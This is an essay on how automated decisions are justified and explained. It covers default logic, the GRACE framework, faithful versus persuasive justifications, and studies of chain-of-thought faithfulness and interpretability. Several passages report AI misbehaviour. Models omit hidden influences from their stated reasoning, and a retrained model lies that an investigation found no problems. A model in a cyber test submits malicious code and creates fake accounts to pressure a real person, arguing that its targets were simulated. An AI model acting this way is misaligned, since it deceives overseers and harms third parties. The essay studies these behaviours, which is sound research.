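People can agree that a decision must be morally justified and still disagree about what would justify it. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 people who need a kidney. Fifty are black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm puts all the white patients first. Tom, who is black and 57th in the queue, seems to have a strong complaint, because the younger patients can expect more years of life from a transplant and race should play no part. But one could defend even this queue if a fair lottery had produced it. Babic and colleagues think a lottery would usually be the wrong way to allocate kidneys, though it might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency.

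Tom could also question whether the lottery was fair. The chance that a fair draw would put all fifty white patients first is about 1 in 10²⁹, so he would have very good reason to think that something else determined the order.

### Justified agency and the drive to the hospital

In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) describes a man who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, but takes care not to hit other cars. Afterwards he explains that his friend's life was in danger, and that this mattered more than traffic laws or politeness to other drivers.

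Langley wants machines to be able to defend themselves in this way, and defines three abilities:

- explainable agency, which is giving the reasons for one's activities on request;
- normative agency, which is following the norms of one's society as far as possible; and
- justified agency, which is following those norms and explaining one's activities in terms of them.

The driver could have answered with his goal alone, which was to reach the hospital quickly. That would have been true, but it would be equally true of someone late for a shift there. What justifies his driving, if anything does, is the danger to his friend. (If the friend had only had indigestion, the same answer would at best have been an excuse.)

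Langley hypothesizes that any system with the first two abilities will also have the third, with no further machinery. He argues that this doesn't follow from the definitions and needs testing, because norms may require richer explanations than goals do. He proposes adding each of the first two abilities to an existing agent separately, then combining them and checking whether the agent gives acceptable justifications.

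The hypothesis assumes that norms are a kind of goal, so an agent that can report its goals can report its norms in the same way. But an agent can follow norms without representing them. For example, a delivery robot whose map omits every street closed to vehicles obeys the closures, and it can truthfully explain that it took the shortest route on its map. If a customer asks why it avoided a closed street, it can't cite the closure, because it has no information about closures. Langley could reply that this robot isn't fully explainable, since it can't give all the reasons for its route. That would save the hypothesis but make it closer to a definition. The hypothesis is more plausible for agents that store their norms explicitly.

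### Computing what would have been worse

In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) built a system of this kind to put Langley's definition into practice. In their test case, a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. It could walk out without paying. One of its rules forbids leaving the shop with anything it has not bought, and another requires it to leave with everything.

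Each item that breaks a rule adds to the robot's "violation cost". Every rule has a weight and a priority. The robot can trade off rules with the same priority according to their weights, but nothing gained under a lower-priority rule can make up for breaking a higher-priority one. The rule against stealing has the higher priority here, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch. If the two rules had equal priority and the rule against stealing had the smaller weight, the robot would have stolen the watch.

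When someone asks the robot why it did something, the program first checks that it did. If asked why it bought nothing, the robot replies that it bought the glasses. The program then checks whether the robot could have done otherwise. If asked why it didn't buy everything, the robot replies that this was impossible. If there was an alternative, the program works out a course of action that includes it and compares how well the two courses of action follow the robot's rules. If asked why it left without the watch, the robot can answer that taking both items and paying for one would have broken a more important rule. But if asked why it bought the glasses, it answers that buying the watch instead would have been just as good, because its rules permitted either purchase without favouring one.

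These are contrastive explanations in which the relevant difference is which rules the agent would have broken. A serious gap is that the program assumes the robot always acts as well as its rules allow. It never checks whether the alternative would have been better, so the robot can report that it broke a rule but not that it should have done something else.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) gives an agent policies about what it may do (authorisations) and what it must do or avoid (obligations). Some policies are strict, while others allow exceptions, such as the policy that a self-driving car is normally permitted to drive through a green light. The agent can break a policy, but it incurs a penalty.

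The main example is a program that schedules nurses. A schedule gets 5 penalty points for each understaffed shift, plus one for each missing nurse, and 3 for ignoring a nurse's preference. To explain a decision, the program adds the alternative as a requirement, runs the scheduler again and reports which policies the new schedule breaks. Zelda had Saturday 3 February off because giving her any shift that day would have violated her preference to have Saturdays off. Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February because, in the alternative schedule, Yanni would have had to work a night shift instead of the day shift she prefers.

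The answer about Howard overstates what the program found. The program stopped searching for an alternative after five seconds because the search was taking too long, and it used the latest schedule it had. It still reported that all possible schedules would violate policies. A note adds that other schedules might violate different policies, but doesn't mention that one might violate none. Merhout and Inclezan showed this answer to 12 people, and five wanted more information.

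Howard might also have a complaint that the program can't detect. None of its policies concerns his preferences, and in the first three days of February he works an evening shift, a night shift and an early-morning shift. He could reasonably say that he gets whatever the others don't want. Of the 20 policies, one covers understaffing, one covers consecutive days off, and 18 cover the preferences of particular nurses. None requires unpopular shifts to be shared fairly, so the program would never report unfairness to Howard as a violation.

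### The hospital drive in default logic

Penalties tell an agent which option costs least, but they don't distinguish a reason that loses to a stronger one from a reason that no longer applies. A logic developed by the philosopher John Horty can do this. It uses defaults, which are rules of the form "if X, then normally Y". According to Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, a reason is the X of a default that applies to the situation. Langley's driver has two:

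- D1: if a passenger has a ruptured appendix, speed.
- D2: if the road has a speed limit, don't speed.

D1 has priority over D2. To work out what the driver should do, we consider every set of defaults he might accept, which Horty calls a scenario. Relative to a scenario, a default is

- triggered if its "if" part follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions;
- conflicted if the facts and the scenario's conclusions contradict its own conclusion;
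- defeated if a stronger triggered default has a contrary conclusion; and
- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

The driver is looking for a stable scenario, meaning one that contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it.

| The driver accepts | Binding defaults | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | D1 | no |
| D1 only | D1 | yes |
| D2 only | none | no |
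| both | none | no |

Only the scenario with D1 alone is stable, so he should speed. (Horty also requires that a scenario not support itself, as one containing only "if A, then A" would.) The result also shows the justification, which is that his friend's condition is a reason to speed, the speed limit is a reason not to, and the first reason takes priority.

Now suppose a doctor in the back seat treats the friend and says that a few minutes will make no difference. This triggers another default:

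- D3: if a doctor says that speed makes no difference, disregard D1.

In Horty's logic, an excluded default cannot be triggered. With D1 excluded, nothing defeats D2, and the only stable scenario contains D2 and D3. The driver should therefore keep to the limit.

The driver should also slow down if there is no doctor but children are crossing the road, assuming that their safety is a stronger reason than his friend's condition. His friend's condition is still a reason to speed, just as the dinner promise was still a reason to meet the friend. He might therefore have to make up for the delay, perhaps by phoning ahead so that a surgeon is ready. If he slows down on the doctor's advice, he has nothing to make up for. He does the same thing in both cases, but the justifications are different.

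Horty argues that excluding a reason differs from reducing its weight to nothing, although some philosophers equate the two and he once held a similar view. In his example, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The captain's order now stands. But if the colonel had excluded the major's order by pushing its weight below some threshold, the captain's order would have been excluded too, because it was weaker than the major's.

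The doctor's advice also shows that the same fact can be a reason in one case and not in another. *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) uses this logic to examine Dancy's argument that, because reasons vary in this way, morality does not consist of general principles. The hospital example suggests that this doesn't follow, since the same general defaults cover the drive with the doctor and without.

### GRACE

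Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, use a version of Horty's logic to control an AI agent. They object to designs in which one opaque function both pursues the agent's goals and decides what is acceptable. GRACE separates these tasks. A "moral module" uses defaults to determine which types of action are permitted, the original agent chooses an action of a permitted type, and a "guard" blocks any action that isn't permitted. When the agent does something wrong, a "moral advisor" outside the system specifies what the agent should have done and why. The advisor might be a person, a committee or a set of publicly agreed rules.

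An imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model starts with a default to protect private information and a stronger default to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the assistant's moral module permits only actions that protect it, and the assistant does nothing. An advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds a default to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy default, the only one triggered in this case.

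In a second case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting the danger still takes priority over privacy, but no priority has been set between reporting it and following the patient's wishes. GRACE therefore permits both, and the language model chooses between them. If the assistant calls for help, the moral module can show that the call was permitted. It can't show that calling was better than respecting the patient's wish, because the language model made that choice and its reasoning is hidden.

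An advisor could settle this conflict too, but perhaps only after the assistant had made the wrong choice. When the system learns from individual cases, people don't have to anticipate every dilemma, but some patients will encounter a dilemma before the system has a rule for it. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations of GRACE but have not yet tested how well a full version works with human advisors.

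### Whose norms?

All these systems justify an action only relative to norms that someone gave them. If we swapped the priorities of the shopping robot's two rules, it would buy one item and steal the other. If asked why, it would say that leaving without the second item would have broken a more important rule, and its logic would be as good as before.

Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a starker case from earlier work on machine ethics. An agent does not know whether the ethical thing to do is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. The best strategy is to ask and then follow the answer. The example may be a joke, but Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, by the model's standard, killing three people could be the morally best action.

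People also get their norms, like many of their goals, from others, so machines are not unusual in depending on norms from outside. But this doesn't show that the norms are good. A thief can't justify a theft by citing the rules of his gang.

Explicit norms give people something to disagree with. Knoks and Slavkovik note that an agent trained on rewards can offer no real justification beyond "it maximized the reward". But when the shopping robot answers that stealing is worse than leaving without the watch, it states a ranking that someone could reject. Howard could read the 20 policies, notice that none of them protects him from getting all the unpopular shifts, and ask for another. Explicit policies can still be wrong, but their faults are easier to find.

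GRACE's norms are open to correction, but Jahn and colleagues make the moral advisor the "ultimate authority" on them and acknowledge that the quality of the system's reasons depends on the quality of the advice. If a lender using GRACE appointed its own sales department as the advisor, Ana would be no better off. Much therefore depends on who the advisor is and whether the people affected by the decisions can get their objections heard.

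The system could also give reasons for its priorities. In Horty's logic, the ranking of two defaults can be the conclusion of another default. The driver's car might rank an emergency above the speed limit because the traffic code makes an exception for emergencies. But one can then ask what justifies that further default.

Babic and colleagues argue that collecting more data won't settle which ethical principle to adopt, because the facts a model can learn do not determine the answer. They also argue that learning what most people think is not enough, because slavery was wrong however many people supported it. They conclude that justifications should not, in general, be automated.

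That conclusion seems too broad. Programs are good at working out what a set of rules implies, and a hospital manager could hardly check by hand every schedule in which Howard works the day shift. Their argument is much stronger for choosing and defending the rules. Ana's lender can let software show that 2 points is less than 5, but if she asks why the rules should deduct 3 points for a missed payment, someone at the lender has to answer.

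## Whether a justification must give the reasons that produced the decision

Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with a neural network that nobody on its staff understands, and the network refuses her a loan because of her surname. An employee who doesn't know the reason reads her file and writes to her that someone who earns €40,000 and has missed two payments probably can't repay. This may well be a good reason not to lend to her, but it isn't why the lender refused her.

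Some philosophers think a justification must include the reasons that produced the decision, because anyone who acts on a machine's advice needs to know the considerations behind it. Others think a justification that omits those reasons could be perfectly good, because what matters to them is whether the decision was correct, even if the machine relied on something irrelevant, such as a surname.

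### Herbert and the hiring system

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people need the considerations behind the advice. In their example, Herbert is a human resources manager who uses a program that recommends which applicants to keep. The program recommends rejecting April, a black woman, because of her race and sex. An independent body has accredited it, so Herbert has good grounds for thinking it unbiased, and he rejects her. In outline, the argument is that

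- when a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who is morally responsible for it;
- if software decides alone, there is often no such person, so a human should make the final decision;
- people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing;
- someone who follows a program's advice without an explanation of it often isn't in that position; and
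- the program should therefore give its reasons.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for demanding a responsible person. People who can expect blame take more care, and victims of discrimination should have someone they can justly be angry with. April's case differs from that of a natural disaster victim, who has nobody to blame, because many people helped to set up the system that harmed her.

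Baum and colleagues argue that blame cannot always shift from Herbert to the developers, who did nothing wrong if they could not have foreseen the harm or if they built the least biased system possible. Baum and colleagues do find it acceptable for software to decide alone in some cases, such as when a self-driving car has no time to hand over to a person or when the only question is which film to recommend.

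The argument depends most on the claim about knowledge. If someone turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April, but not that he is discriminating against her. He would have known if the program had reported that it counted her race against her. Even a list of seemingly innocent factors, such as her college, hobbies and postcode, might have made him suspicious if he recognised the college as historically black. He could then have checked how the program rated similar candidates.

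In another version of the case, Herbert has already read the applications and put April in his top three because of her Yale degree, work experience and foreign language. The program leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues think either choice would be arbitrary and he would not be directly responsible for it. They add that the program's advice is pointless when its selections match his.

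Both claims seem too strong. A second opinion that agrees with one's own can be a good reason for more confidence, and Herbert might also know that the program has been right more often than he has. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can help, but they say one is hard to establish for a task like hiring. A company seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done. A manager who knows he is choosing blindly also seems responsible at least for choosing that way. But Baum and colleagues' case for explanations doesn't need either claim, because it's already a problem if Herbert can't make a well-founded decision about April.

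Baum and colleagues want the program to report its motivating reasons, which for a program are the information that led to its recommendation. If the program is malfunctioning, that information may include nothing that really counts against April, and Herbert needs to see that. He also needs to know what role each piece of information played. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The program treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree, and also as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. The counterfactual explanation that the program would have recommended April without the bribe would not show him where his assessment differs from the program's.

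A neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to reasons like these, or nothing people could understand. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives similar recommendations in similar cases, much as LIME does, and reporting that model's reasons instead. This suggestion weakens their position, because they reject "confabulations" and a simplified model can easily produce them.

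### Justifiable AI

The opposing view is that Herbert is asking for the wrong information. Its defenders imagine a system called Justifiable AI, which consists of two models. A black box makes recommendations, and a second model, trained on the subject in question and on moral philosophy, argues for them. The second model may give reasons that had nothing to do with how the black box reached its output. The case for this is that

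- before accepting a recommendation, people need to know whether and why it is correct;
- the facts and the relevant standard make it correct, not the process that led to it; and
- programs mostly rely on proxies, which are facts that merely tend to accompany the ones that matter, so a true account of the process may omit everything that makes the recommendation correct.

Their main example is a man with terminal cancer, who comes from a culture in which shared meals are central and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy food. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would take that enjoyment away. A program recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. His doctor, who has overlooked how much food matters to him, favours chemotherapy. A faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the recommendation, would mention his ethnicity, and he and his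 doctor might reject good advice as a result. A justification would instead cite the importance of food to him, and the doctor would see her mistake.

This is persuasive only because we already know the program is right about this patient. It might well recommend the same treatment to another man of the same ethnicity who doesn't care about food. A doctor who knows that the program based its recommendation on ethnicity has a reason to ask her patient what he wants. If she knows only the second model's justification, she might not think to ask, because it contains a plausible claim about people from his background.

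Herbert would have a similar problem. The second model's argument might be that people with April's strengths tend to leave quickly. If that is true, he can use it, however the black box reached its recommendation. But the second model's task is to defend whatever the black box recommends. If the black box had put April first, the argument would have cited her degree and work experience in her favor. Herbert should therefore treat the argument as he would a lawyer's, and he would do better to ask for the considerations on both sides.

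### Cost as a proxy for need

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra care. It predicted what each patient's treatment would cost, on the assumption that patients who cost more need more care. The predictions were accurate. But black patients cost less than equally ill white patients because they received less care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

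Suppose that Faye, who is black, and Gail, who is white, have the same four chronic illnesses. Gail's care will probably cost €10,000 next year. Faye sees doctors less often, so hers will probably cost €6,000. Only patients whose expected cost is at least €8,000 get extra care, so Gail gets it and Faye doesn't.

If Faye's doctor asks for the considerations behind the decision, the answer is that €6,000 is less than €8,000. This lets the doctor question whether low costs are any reason to deny someone care, but she can learn that Faye is as ill as Gail only from their medical records.

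If the doctor asks for a justification instead, the result depends on what data the second model has. If it has Faye's records, it would have to argue that someone with four chronic illnesses doesn't need extra care, and the doctor would probably notice that something was wrong. If it has only the cost data, it might give the reasonable-sounding but false justification that Faye's low expected costs indicate fairly good health.

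Defenders of Justifiable AI point out that even a complete account of the algorithm would not settle whether its decisions were correct. Perhaps extra care should go to the patients who would benefit most rather than to the sickest, and expected costs might be a good predictor of that benefit. They are right that whether the decisions were correct is a separate question, but anyone who wants to repair the algorithm has to know that it predicts costs. A justification of the decision about Gail would be entirely sound, because she is seriously ill and should get the care, but it would give no hint of the problem.

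### Reliability and false justifications

One objection to Justifiable AI is that the second model's arguments add nothing if we already know how often the black box is right. Suppose one program is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while another is right 80% of the time and argues for its answers. When they disagree, it seems obvious that we should trust the more accurate one. But this could be one of the rare cases where the more accurate program is wrong, and the other program's argument might reveal a decisive fact that it missed.

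The reply is correct, but the argument has to be very good. If there are only two possible answers and the programs make mistakes independently, then

- the more accurate program is right and the other wrong in 0.99 × 0.2 = 19.8% of cases; and
- the more accurate program is wrong and the other right in 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8% of cases.

When the two programs disagree, the more accurate one is right about 25 times as often as it is wrong. To make the odds even, the other program would have to give a kind of argument that it is 25 times as likely to produce when it is right as when it is wrong. Pointing out an allergy in the patient's file, which the doctor can check, might meet this test. A well-written argument would not meet it if the program's arguments are equally well written when it is wrong.

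A program that always produces a justification will also produce one for a wrong decision, and people may believe it. Defenders of Justifiable AI accept this risk and say justifications should supplement reliable systems, not replace them. They also think people are better at finding other people's mistakes than their own, which is why scientists use peer review. They argue that any justification of a wrong decision must contain a false statement or a bad inference, which an expert may notice.

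This last point is too optimistic, as one of their own examples suggests. A bank's program in effect requires a credit score of 720 from black applicants and 660 from white ones. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. If the bank tells a black applicant with a score of 680 that he needed 720, the justification contains nothing false about him and appeals to a reasonable standard. The refusal is wrong because of how the bank treats white applicants, who need only 660.

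The proposed remedy is for auditors to compare the justifications for many decisions and look for inconsistent standards. This would expose the two thresholds. It would work less well if the second model's justifications referred to credit scores for some applicants, savings for others and job history for the rest, because no two justifications would openly conflict. Auditors would have to compare the decisions rather than the justifications.

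Defenders of Justifiable AI also argue that the human's decision has to be fair, not the program's. Suppose a banker reads each justification, checks it against the bank's usual standard, and overrules the program when it doesn't fit. She then decides for good reasons even if the program's recommendation rested on bad ones. This seems right, and it brings the two sides of the dispute much closer together, because the decision is the banker's and the justification does give the reasons that produced it. But if she approves whatever the program recommends, the justification plays no part in her decision, and she can't claim its reasons as her own.

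### Whether machines face a double standard

We rarely insist on knowing a person's real reasons for a decision. To check whether a loan officer is fair, we look at the reasons she states and whether she applies them consistently. She might not know her real reasons. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen based on quality, and almost all of them denied that position had affected their choice. In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people demand more transparency from automated decisions than human decision-makers could provide.

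People lack perfect self-knowledge, so we shouldn't expect it from machines. But we don't always take people's stated reasons on trust. When someone accuses an employer of discrimination, a court may examine how the employer treated other staff, because the employer's stated reason may not be the real one.

Stating a reason also tends to commit a person to it. A loan officer who tells Ana that two missed payments are too many has some reason to refuse the next applicant with two, and colleagues can hold the officer to that standard. A justification by a second model doesn't change how the network decides, so the network will go on refusing people because of their surnames. It may also decide far more cases than any loan officer could.

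A better account is sometimes available. The formula originally used to refuse Ana shows exactly how she got 2 points, so it would be odd to accept a guess from the lender just because a human could have offered nothing better.

### What language models leave out

This dispute matters in practice for language models because they can write a justification for anything on request. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, but this text may not report how the model reached its answer.

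*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts research from 2023 that gave grounds to doubt whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer. Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. It changed much more on some tasks than on others. Where the answer hardly changes, the model probably reached it some other way.

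In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints into multiple-choice questions and gave them to two reasoning models. When the hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation doesn't necessarily disclose more of what influenced the answer.

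Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The average rate across the models was 53.9% when the hint was an answer the user seemed to favour and 35.5% when the hint appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

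These figures depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same cases with three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The test also covers only influences that the experimenters planted, so a model could acknowledge every hint and still omit something else that affected its answer.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on the kind of hint. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Its explanations are therefore probably more useful for catching bad influences than for learning how it solved a problem.

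Customers usually see a model's answer but not the reasoning before it, and the answer may reveal much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper to Young's, cites a keyword search that found references to the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. This is a rough measure, since a text can contain a keyword without admitting that the hint mattered, but the gap is large. If Ana's lender used such a model, its staff might find her surname in the reasoning while the letter to Ana mentioned only her payments.

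Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem for some questions by having a model translate the question into a short program, which a computer then runs. The program does produce the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model translated the question as it did. The method works for arithmetic or logic, but few questions about what someone ought to do can be put into code.

### Models that report their own workings

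In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. This explanation is a good justification of 95 because anyone can use it to check the answer, but it is a false account of how the model got there.

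The model had probably learned from its training text how people explain addition, and had no access to its own method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the claim that a model can, with the right prompting or training, report facts about its own processing that others could not reliably infer from its behaviour.

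There is some evidence that models can learn to describe their own internal processes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to do this, for example by describing what an internal feature represents. Without this training, models often couldn't do it, but a small amount was enough to teach them. Models also learned to explain themselves more accurately than other models learned to explain them. However, the training changed the models, and their explanations described them as they were before it.

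*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses prediction as the test, much as Langley and colleagues proposed for autonomous agents. The experimenters replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. A third model predicted what the original model would do in related cases better when it was given the original model's own explanations than when it was given the replacements. This held even for Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning first, so the advantage can't come entirely from having seen that reasoning.

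However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) than at predicting that of other models. Apparent self-knowledge may therefore be general knowledge about how language models behave, just as the shoppers may have relied on general ideas about why people choose stockings. Either way, people or models could explain themselves better than others can and still be wrong fairly often.

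Researchers can try to translate a model's internal activity directly into words instead of asking the model about itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of this activity, which is a long list of numbers, and another copy to turn the description back into the numbers. Both were rewarded more the closer the reconstructed numbers were to the originals. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, but a description with no information about the activity would be useless for reconstructing it. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took its situation for a test without mentioning this in its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings by other methods.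 This seems necessary because a description could include some false details and still allow a close reconstruction.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that translating internal activity into text is proving feasible and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them may be growing because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less than it used to.

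### Good arguments and the decisions behind them

Justifiable AI requires models to argue well but does not require them to have self-knowledge. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested nine models on 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer. For each response, a judge model identified the type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and asked the critical questions that argumentation theorists associate with that type. Two judge models then scored whether the answers contained acceptable claims, kept to the point and gave sufficient grounds for the conclusion. Henselmans and colleagues applied this procedure separately to the reasoning before each decision and the justification after it.

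The models did fairly well. Their defences failed at least one criterion in 18.2% of the scored cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. In the weak defences, the models mostly hedged under questioning and seldom contradicted the original argument. The test measures the quality that Justifiable AI requires, but passing it is no evidence of faithfulness, because a model can defend an argument well without having used it to decide.

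In at least one dilemma in five, each model justified its decision with a different type of argument from the one in its reasoning. Appeals to consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications, so anyone who read only the justifications would overestimate how much consequences had mattered. Some of the differences may be due to inconsistent classification by the one model that classified all the arguments. The models also defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, but they could see both texts when defending their reasoning, which gave them an advantage.

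A model's stated reasons can also change with its training. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) took rules of thumb about fairness and cheating drawn from online discussions and had a separate model write self-interested opposites. They trained three small models on each version and gave them dilemmas in which an AI assistant must reveal or conceal something, such as favouritism in a promotion. They then sorted a sample of the models' stated reasons by type.

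Without special instructions, the original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40% of cases and moral principles in another 40%. After training on the self-interested rules, it cited self-interest in 85%. Pixtral shifted less, citing self-interest in about 65% of cases, and Qwen still gave moral reasons in about 70%. Even the retrained LLaMA cited moral principles every time when told to be honest and fair, and the original model cited self-interest in 85% of cases when given a contrary instruction. Each condition had only 20 responses.

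Nguyen and colleagues argue that such reasons are useful for accountability even if the model made them up afterwards. We judge people by the accounts they give, and a shift in a model's accounts can reveal what someone trained it on. This is plausible for an auditor who compares many responses. In one case, the retrained LLaMA reported that an investigation had found no problems, and its stated reason was that the truth might damage the company's reputation. An auditor could learn a lot from that reason even if it did not produce the lie.

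It is less useful for judging a single response, since one line of instructions can replace self-interest with high principle. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the retrained models stated their positions more explicitly and consistently than the models trained on the ordinary rules, and they point out that a coherent account of a harmful act is harder to challenge than a muddled one.

A model may even state the right reason and act against it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI (2026) reports that during one such test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an uninvolved person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure them into accepting it. No harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulations.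 The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Someone who only asked the model about the attack would have got a good answer. The model identified the fact that counted most strongly against attacking, but attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

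### Which purposes need faithfulness

Whether an account has to be faithful depends on what people want to do with it.

| Purpose | Does the account have to be faithful? |
|---|---|
| Show that a particular decision was right | No. It needs true facts and a defensible standard. |
| Decide whether to follow a program's advice | Not if the user can check the reasons. If she can't, she needs to know what the advice depended on, or at least how reliable the program is. |
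| Predict what the system will do next | Partly. It must be right about how the output depends on the inputs, but it can leave out the steps in between. |
| Find and repair a fault in the system | Yes. A sound justification of a correct decision can hide the fault. |
| Find out whether the system discriminates | Yes, unless someone can compare its decisions about many people. |
| Praise or blame the person who decided | Yes, but it must be faithful to that person's reasons, which may differ from the program's. |

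Both sides are therefore right about some of these purposes. Baum and colleagues want to hold someone responsible and to catch biased advice, which usually requires knowing what the advice depended on. Defenders of Justifiable AI want people to accept correct decisions and reject incorrect ones, and a good argument can be enough for that if people can check it.

The employee who wrote to Ana could show that a loan would be a bad idea without knowing about the surname. But if she wrote "we refused you because you missed two payments", she told Ana something false. She could instead have written that she had reviewed the application herself and would refuse it because of the missed payments. That would be honest only if she had the power to approve the loan and would have approved it if Ana's record had been better.

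## Whether a convincing explanation is a good one: experiments with people

Ana cannot tell from the employee's letter whether its reasons are the real ones. She can only judge how convincing they are, and many experiments on explanations measure little more than that. But a convincing explanation could leave her worse off, for instance if it persuaded her not to check her record for a clerical error.

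### Four things an explanation can achieve

| Aim | How researchers usually measure it | How an explanation could achieve only this |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People rate how clear, complete or useful the explanation is. | Ana likes the polite letter, but it tells her nothing she can use. |
| Trust | People rate how reliable the system is, or how willing they would be to depend on it. | Ana believes the lender is careful, but it isn't. |
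| Understanding | People predict what the system will do in new cases. | Ana can work out anyone's points, but she doesn't know that her record contains an error. |
| Better decisions | Researchers compare people's decisions with the correct answers. | Ana appeals when she should, but she couldn't say how the formula works. |

People make better decisions with a system if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance, as when a doctor adopts a wrong diagnosis or Ana accepts a wrong refusal instead of appealing.

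In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues measure reliance by comparing people's decisions before and after they see the advice. They count how often people correct a wrong answer because of good advice, and how often they abandon a right answer because of bad advice. Overall accuracy can hide the second number. If a program is right 80% of the time and its users 60%, users who copy it gain 20 percentage points without learning to recognise any of its mistakes.

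An explanation that succeeds on one measure may not succeed on others. In Omeiza's driving study, the "why not" explanations helped people predict the car's next action, but people rated the plain "why" explanations higher. Understanding a model does not guarantee good decisions either. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a simple model. Those who could see how a model with few inputs worked were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

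Trust is also different from reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) points out that people may over-rely on a system because they trust it too much, but also by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", which means showing people selected information to make them trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which means giving them all the relevant information and letting them decide, but their correlation covers both.

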